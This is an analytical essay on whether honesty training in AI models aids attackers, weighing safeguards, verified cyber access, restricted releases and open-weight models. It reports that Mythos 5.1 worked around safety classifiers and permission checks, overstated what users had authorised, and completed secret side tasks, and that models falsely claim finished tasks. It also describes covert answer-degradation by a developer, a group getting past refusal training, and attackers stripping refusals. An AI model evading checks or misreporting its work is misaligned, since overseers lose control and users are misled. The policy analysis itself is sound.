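| Train for honesty everywhere and stop misuse with separate safeguards | Some blocked requests, identity checks, less privacy | Help with any request the safeguards catch | Attackers whom the safeguards miss get a more reliable model |
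| Leave reports unreliable in dangerous fields, or make them so | False reports, often to defenders | Time spent on checks and false leads | Attackers check results, and honest users may not know they need to |
| Train for honesty about conduct and send those reports to the developer | Less privacy, with no better reports of outcomes | Secrecy | Nobody reads the reports, or the honesty spreads to ordinary answers |
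| Restrict or delay access to the most capable models | A wait, or no access | The whole model | Equally capable models reach the public anyway |

### What developers' written rules require

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants Claude to behave. Anthropic uses it in training and treats it as the final authority on its aims for the model. Claude may refuse all or part of a task without giving reasons, but it should make clear that it isn't helping. If it does help, it should either do its best or point out where it is holding back. The constitution forbids "deceptively sandbagging", which means deliberately giving a worse answer while implying that it is Claude's best. The passage has no exception for users Claude distrusts, so it rules out the fake answers that some models give to harmful requests. The blogger thezvi, who quotes the passage in *Open Problems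 With Claude's Constitution*, considers it a good rule for people too.

Anthropic treats sincere assertions differently from "performative assertions", such as playing devil's advocate or speaking as a character, as thezvi explains in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. A report on whether a task succeeded is a sincere assertion, so the exception for performative ones shouldn't weaken honesty about outcomes. But the current text of *Claude's Constitution* covers only general-access models, and Anthropic has some specialised models that don't fully fit it.

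OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company, in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), calls its formal framework for model behaviour. The 2025 version includes the rule "Do not lie" and a separate rule against helping with illicit behaviour, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The honesty rule applies at the "user level", which ranks below the instructions of companies that build products on the model. OpenAI intended the 2025 text to cover every reason its models should refuse a request. If it does, a model has no unwritten reason to withhold help and no need to disguise a refusal as a bad answer. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the Spec.

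Models don't always follow such rules. Anthropic sells one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with stricter safeguards on Fable. The *System Card* (2026) reports that this model is more likely than recent Claude models to follow instructions to state things it knows are false, if it thinks little harm will result.

No leading laboratory appears to have published an assessment of whether honesty training helps attackers. Anthropic has published most of the material for one, including its honesty rules, its statement that false results hampered GTG-1002, and its finding that overconfidence makes Claude less dangerous in biology. But these are in separate documents, and Anthropic hasn't weighed them against each other.

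### Honest models behind separate safeguards

Anthropic mostly relies on safeguards that work whether or not Claude's reports are true. Guru and colleagues describe automatic systems that detect and block prohibited activity on Anthropic's most capable models, such as ransomware development or mass data theft. Claude Fable 5.2 passes many flagged questions about cybersecurity and biology to less capable models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. This keeps malicious users from getting those answers from the strongest model, though the weaker models may still help them.

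Anthropic switched on the biological safeguards as a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could no longer confidently rule out that its best model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons. Anthropic said in 2025 that the safeguards combine real-time classifiers, later monitoring, access controls, rewards for people who report weaknesses, intelligence about attackers, and rapid-response plans.

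Most users rarely notice the safeguards. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes early data from Anthropic in which more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never switched to a weaker model. In a test of scientific research by agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, while Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 75.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The safeguards mainly hinder people who work in security and biology. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it set the cyber safeguards to block some harmless work because the model had become better at hacking and the company wanted a wider margin of safety.

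Security workers can apply for fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has offered three levels of access since October 2026.

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks to test defences, developing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, but currently longer |
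| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users, after a review in collaboration with the US government | None |

At every level, Anthropic forbids extortion, mass destruction of data, physical damage and any request with stated malicious intent. Applicants have to prove their identity, and Anthropic normally keeps their data so it can watch for misuse. The safeguards may still block permitted work by approved users. According to an earlier version of the *Cyber Verification Program* page, Anthropic may also turn organisations away because of their legal environment, or because they mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. OpenAI runs a similar scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber.

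Verified access complements honesty training because it gives more help to the people who can do the most good with a truthful report. Open-source maintainers, such as those at curl, can apply for access as individuals. With that access, they can see the model's findings and which ones are marked as uncertain. Accidental errors don't favor defenders in this way, because a model that falsely reports that it has confirmed a flaw misleads a verified defender as much as a criminal.

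Verification establishes who somebody is and what work they do, but not what they will do later. Safeguards can also fail by accident. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic's biological classifiers didn't run on contractors' conversations with its models for eleven months, between May 2025 and April 2026, though people working for the company are probably less likely than strangers to be malicious.

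Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos between December 2025 and August 2026, which is mildly encouraging. However, Fable was available for less than three months of that period, and the finding covers only misuse that the company detected.

### Anthropic's hidden safeguards

For about a day in June 2026, Anthropic openly defended a version of the opposite policy. It released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that secretly made the model less effective at some advanced AI development work, such as building the systems that train large models. Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up AI development, not to stop hackers or weapon-makers, but this is the clearest example of a laboratory deliberately giving users worse answers without telling them.

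The system card disclosed the practice in general, but users couldn't tell when it applied to them. Willison (2026) quotes the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Anthropic expected the practice to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent 0.1% of all traffic, about 30% of their requests would have received weakened answers. They probably sent more than 0.1%, so the real share would have been lower, but still far above 0.03%.

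AI researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while hindering everyone else. Interconnects also criticised the policy but accepted that Anthropic was entitled to restrict hacking and biology openly.

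Anthropic apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Its explanation, quoted in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, is the best argument any laboratory has given for secretly giving poor answers. Anthropic argued that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be made robust, which takes time, while a hidden one can be narrower and wrongly affect fewer people. Anthropic switched to openly passing such requests to Claude Opus 4.8, and warned that the new safeguards might be triggered by more harmless requests while it refined them.

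The episode suggests that counting wrongly affected requests understates the harm from secrecy. Someone who is openly refused can appeal, rephrase an innocent question or use another model, but someone given a secretly weakened answer may build on it. Other people in the field also have to wonder whether each disappointing answer reflects the model's real ability.

The practice was also in tension with the constitution, under which Claude shouldn't hide that it is holding back. The model didn't necessarily lie, because Anthropic weakened it from outside. It could have done its best in that state and truthfully said so, and the user would still have received a misleading answer. Honesty training wouldn't prevent this, because it was the company that deceived the user.

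### Imperfect safeguards and accidental errors

Safeguards miss some attackers, and honesty training gives those attackers a more reliable model. This is the most serious objection to combining honesty in all settings with separate safeguards. GTG-1002 persuaded Claude to help despite its refusal training, but Claude's false results then made extra work for the group. A developer that removes false results also removes this obstacle.

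The size of the loss depends on how many attackers get past the safeguards. Suppose 100 malicious groups try to use a model, safeguards stop a share $b$ of them, and each remaining group completes $g$ more harmful tasks a month than it could with ordinary tools. Together, the remaining groups complete $100(1-b)g$ extra tasks a month. In the invented example from the first section, honesty raises $g$ from 4 to 5. If the safeguards stop 80 of the groups, the monthly total rises from 80 extra tasks to 100.

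The developer could cancel that increase by improving its safeguards. If honesty raises each group's gain from $g$ to $g'$, the safeguards need to stop a new share $b'$ such that

$$1-b' = (1-b)\,\frac{g}{g'}$$

In the example, a laboratory would have to stop 84 groups instead of 80. If it already stopped 99%, it would need to stop 99.2%. This is a reason to strengthen safeguards at the same time as honesty, but the calculation assumes that all groups are alike. The groups that get through may be the most skilled. Those groups do more damage with any model, but they probably already check their results. Outsiders don't know $b$ for any real model.

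The best reply to the objection is that accidental errors are a safeguard nobody controls. Developers did not choose how often they happen and cannot direct them at criminals. If one user in a thousand is malicious, false reports can mislead 999 other people for each attacker they hinder. The errors also tend to disappear as developers improve their products. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had finished a task, an improvement that ordinary customers want. A company that relied on such errors for safety could unintentionally lose that protection with its next update.

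The errors can still hinder attackers while they last. If a developer discovered that its safeguards in some field were failing badly, it might reasonably postpone honesty training there until it had fixed them. But it could also have the model openly decline to judge whether offensive work had succeeded, which would be honest and still give attackers no reliable report.

Honest users are harmed much less when a model says nothing about its results than when it gives false information about them. The maintainer with 100 bug reports, for example, was far worse off trusting random labels than having none. A trusting attacker would also be harmed less by silence than by a lie, so a developer that chose silence would give up some protection. An attacker who already checks everything would lose about the same either way.

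### Reports that only the developer sees

A developer could focus on making its models honest about their conduct and keep the resulting reports to itself, as it can with confessions. It would learn what its models were doing without telling attackers which of their results were real. Honest users would lose some privacy and get no better reports of outcomes, which is a substantial drawback for a defender who needs to know whether a repair worked.

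These reports could also expose attackers. An agent that believes it is carrying out a legitimate security test can still truthfully list the systems it entered and the data it took, even though it has no reason to report a crime. An investigator could then notice that the alleged test had reached 30 unrelated organisations. This would help most if the developer compared reports across many conversations, since a single report might look harmless.

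Anthropic has a particular reason to want such reports. While monitoring Mythos 5.1 inside the company, Anthropic caught rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes after overstating what the user had authorised. These and other unauthorised steps occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. Mythos 5.1 is also among the best models Anthropic has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing secret side tasks undetected. Such a model may be harder to monitor from outside, so truthful reports from the model itself would be more useful.

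The policy depends on someone acting on the reports. By default, the Cyber Verification Program requires that Anthropic staff be able to review automatic safety flags, but some customers have an exemption under which Anthropic doesn't keep their data. Anthropic plans to let eligible customers store the data themselves while automatic monitoring continues.

Training a model to be more honest in private reports can also make its ordinary answers more honest, unless the developer keeps the two apart as Dietz and colleagues did. A developer that limits honesty to private reports to deny attackers truthful reports would therefore have to test whether the limit had worked. Developers less worried about attackers could welcome the more honest answers.

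### Holding back the most capable models

Anthropic at first judged its Mythos-class models too dangerous for general release because they were so good at finding software flaws. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, which it later extended to about 150 more in over fifteen countries. In June 2026, about two months after publishing the system card for Mythos Preview, it released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards. Direct access to the Mythos versions is still limited to vetted organisations and individuals.

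This policy denies attackers both the model's skill and its honesty, and they probably want the skill more. Defenders with early access can use honest reports to find and fix flaws before attackers have a comparable tool. Everyone else has to wait, including small organisations with no security team to apply on their behalf. Users can also lose access for reasons unrelated to them. Claude Mythos 5 became unavailable for a time because of US export controls, and Anthropic then restored it for some American organisations with the government's approval.

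The head start may be short. Anthropic published the system card for Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. By early October it had Opus 5.5, a general-access model that did better than Mythos 5.1 on two hacking tests when Anthropic ran it without safeguards.

| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench | 61.7% | 67.6% |
| CVE Rediscovery | 78.3% | 81.3% |

The public version of Opus 5.5 has safeguards, so ordinary users don't get all of this ability. But within about five weeks, those safeguards had become the main barrier between the public and a restricted model's skill. Restricted access can provide time to improve safeguards and repair software, but laboratories still need to decide how honest the eventual public model should be.

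### Risk assessments that count on false claims

Anthropic measures biological and chemical risk against two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known weapons. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the rare specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached the lower threshold. It treats the model as still below the higher one, partly because of faults in how the model reports its knowledge.

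The system card lists four weaknesses that Anthropic considers "disqualifying" for the higher threshold. Honesty training would affect them very differently.

| Weakness | Would honesty training remove it? |
|---|---|
| It rarely produces new ideas | No |
| It has poor strategic judgment and reassures users about real obstacles | Partly, if it has doubts that it doesn't state |
| It sometimes misrepresents what published studies found | Only where it knows or suspects that its account is wrong |
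| It has poor "technical calibration" | It would help with unqualified estimates, but not with plans that ignore practical limits |

Anthropic uses "technical calibration" to cover whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, whether it gives the right level of detail, and whether its plans fit the user's laboratory space and staff. Even a model whose confidence perfectly matched its accuracy could write a plan that the user can't carry out.

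If honesty training removed the unqualified estimates, Anthropic would have to redo the assessment, though it might well reach the same conclusion. Anthropic found that skilled use of the model already compensated for some of these failures, while the gaps in ideas and knowledge persisted. Those gaps probably matter more to the conclusion than the false confidence. But Anthropic doesn't state whether any one of the four weaknesses would be enough on its own, so outsiders can't tell how much the conclusion depends on each.

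The same reasoning appeared in April, when poor calibration about how complex an experiment should be was one reason for placing Mythos Preview below the higher threshold, according to hugobowne's summary in *CB Threat Models*. It is unclear whether Anthropic is about to remove this weakness. The system card for Mythos 5.1 mentions work on "remedies", but a later passage suggests that this means testing a version closer to the released model, not necessarily improving the model's calibration.

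The evidence for these weaknesses is also thin. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside analysis, agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably falls below the higher threshold. But it points out that most of the case rests on subjective judgments, possibly from fewer than ten experts, with only three on chemical weapons. It also criticises Anthropic for not having an outside organisation check the conclusion. If the model had sounded more or less confident, several of those experts could plausibly have given different ratings.

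Automatic tests can completely fail to measure the value of honesty. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model designs RNA sequences, and its main design score depends on the best sequence it proposes. A model gets full credit for one excellent design among many poor ones, even if it cannot tell which one is excellent. In a laboratory, somebody would have to find the good one. Anthropic now also reports the median score of all the designs, which partly corrects for this, but it still uses the best design to decide whether a result is notable.

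False claims also affect whether a model meets a different threshold, for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic's staff found that Mythos 5.1 often states guesses as facts, exaggerates how complete its work is and fails to verify important claims. Anthropic lists these among the model's main shortcomings compared with the company's human researchers. More honest reports would bring the model closer to replacing those researchers, even if it were no better at research.

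Anthropic gave Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 stronger biological safeguards than its weaker models, although it judged both to be below the higher threshold. This means it doesn't rely on these weaknesses alone, which is sensible because the safeguards would remain if the weaknesses disappeared.

A laboratory could also test in advance whether its conclusion would still hold if the model were more honest, using a trial like the one suggested in the section on biology. Since the more honest model wouldn't exist yet, specialists would have to mark the guesses and errors in the current model's answers. If reviewers with marked answers did far better than those with unmarked ones, the laboratory would know that its assessment depended on the model's false confidence.

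### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are the hardest to safeguard. The developer can't ban a user, require identification, run a classifier on every request or withdraw the model after discovering a problem. Users can also retrain it. The main remaining safeguard is the model's own tendency to refuse. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, even harmless common-sense training weakened that tendency.

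Publishing a model's weights makes the objection about imperfect safeguards much stronger. When a model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can offset the help that honesty gives attackers by raising $b$, the share of malicious groups it stops. After it publishes the weights, it can do almost nothing to raise $b$. If $b$ is zero in the invented example, honesty adds 100 harmful tasks a month across the 100 groups, and the developer cannot offset them.

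Attackers can also undo selected parts of a model's training. They have good reason to remove refusals but none to remove truthful reports of outcomes. Even if a developer trains for both, attackers may therefore end up with a model that reports outcomes truthfully but no longer refuses their requests.

But leaving an open-weight model's reports about its work unreliable isn't a good solution either. People who can retrain a model to stop refusing may also be able to retrain it to report accurately, so unreliable reports mainly hinder attackers without that skill. They also mislead honest users, including defenders who run a model on their own computers because they can't send confidential code to another company. With open-weight models, private reports on conduct don't help the developer, because they go to whoever runs the model.

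The important decisions therefore come before release. A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that an honest model can reveal less of it. It can test the model assuming that someone will remove its refusals, and count any improvement in honesty as part of what that person gains. It should also compare the model with those already available. If an equally capable and honest model is free to download, releasing another gives attackers little extra help, but releasing the first could give them a lot.

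A developer that is unsure can start by offering the honest model only through its own service and decide later whether to publish the weights. If attackers benefit more than expected, the developer can strengthen its safeguards or withdraw the model.
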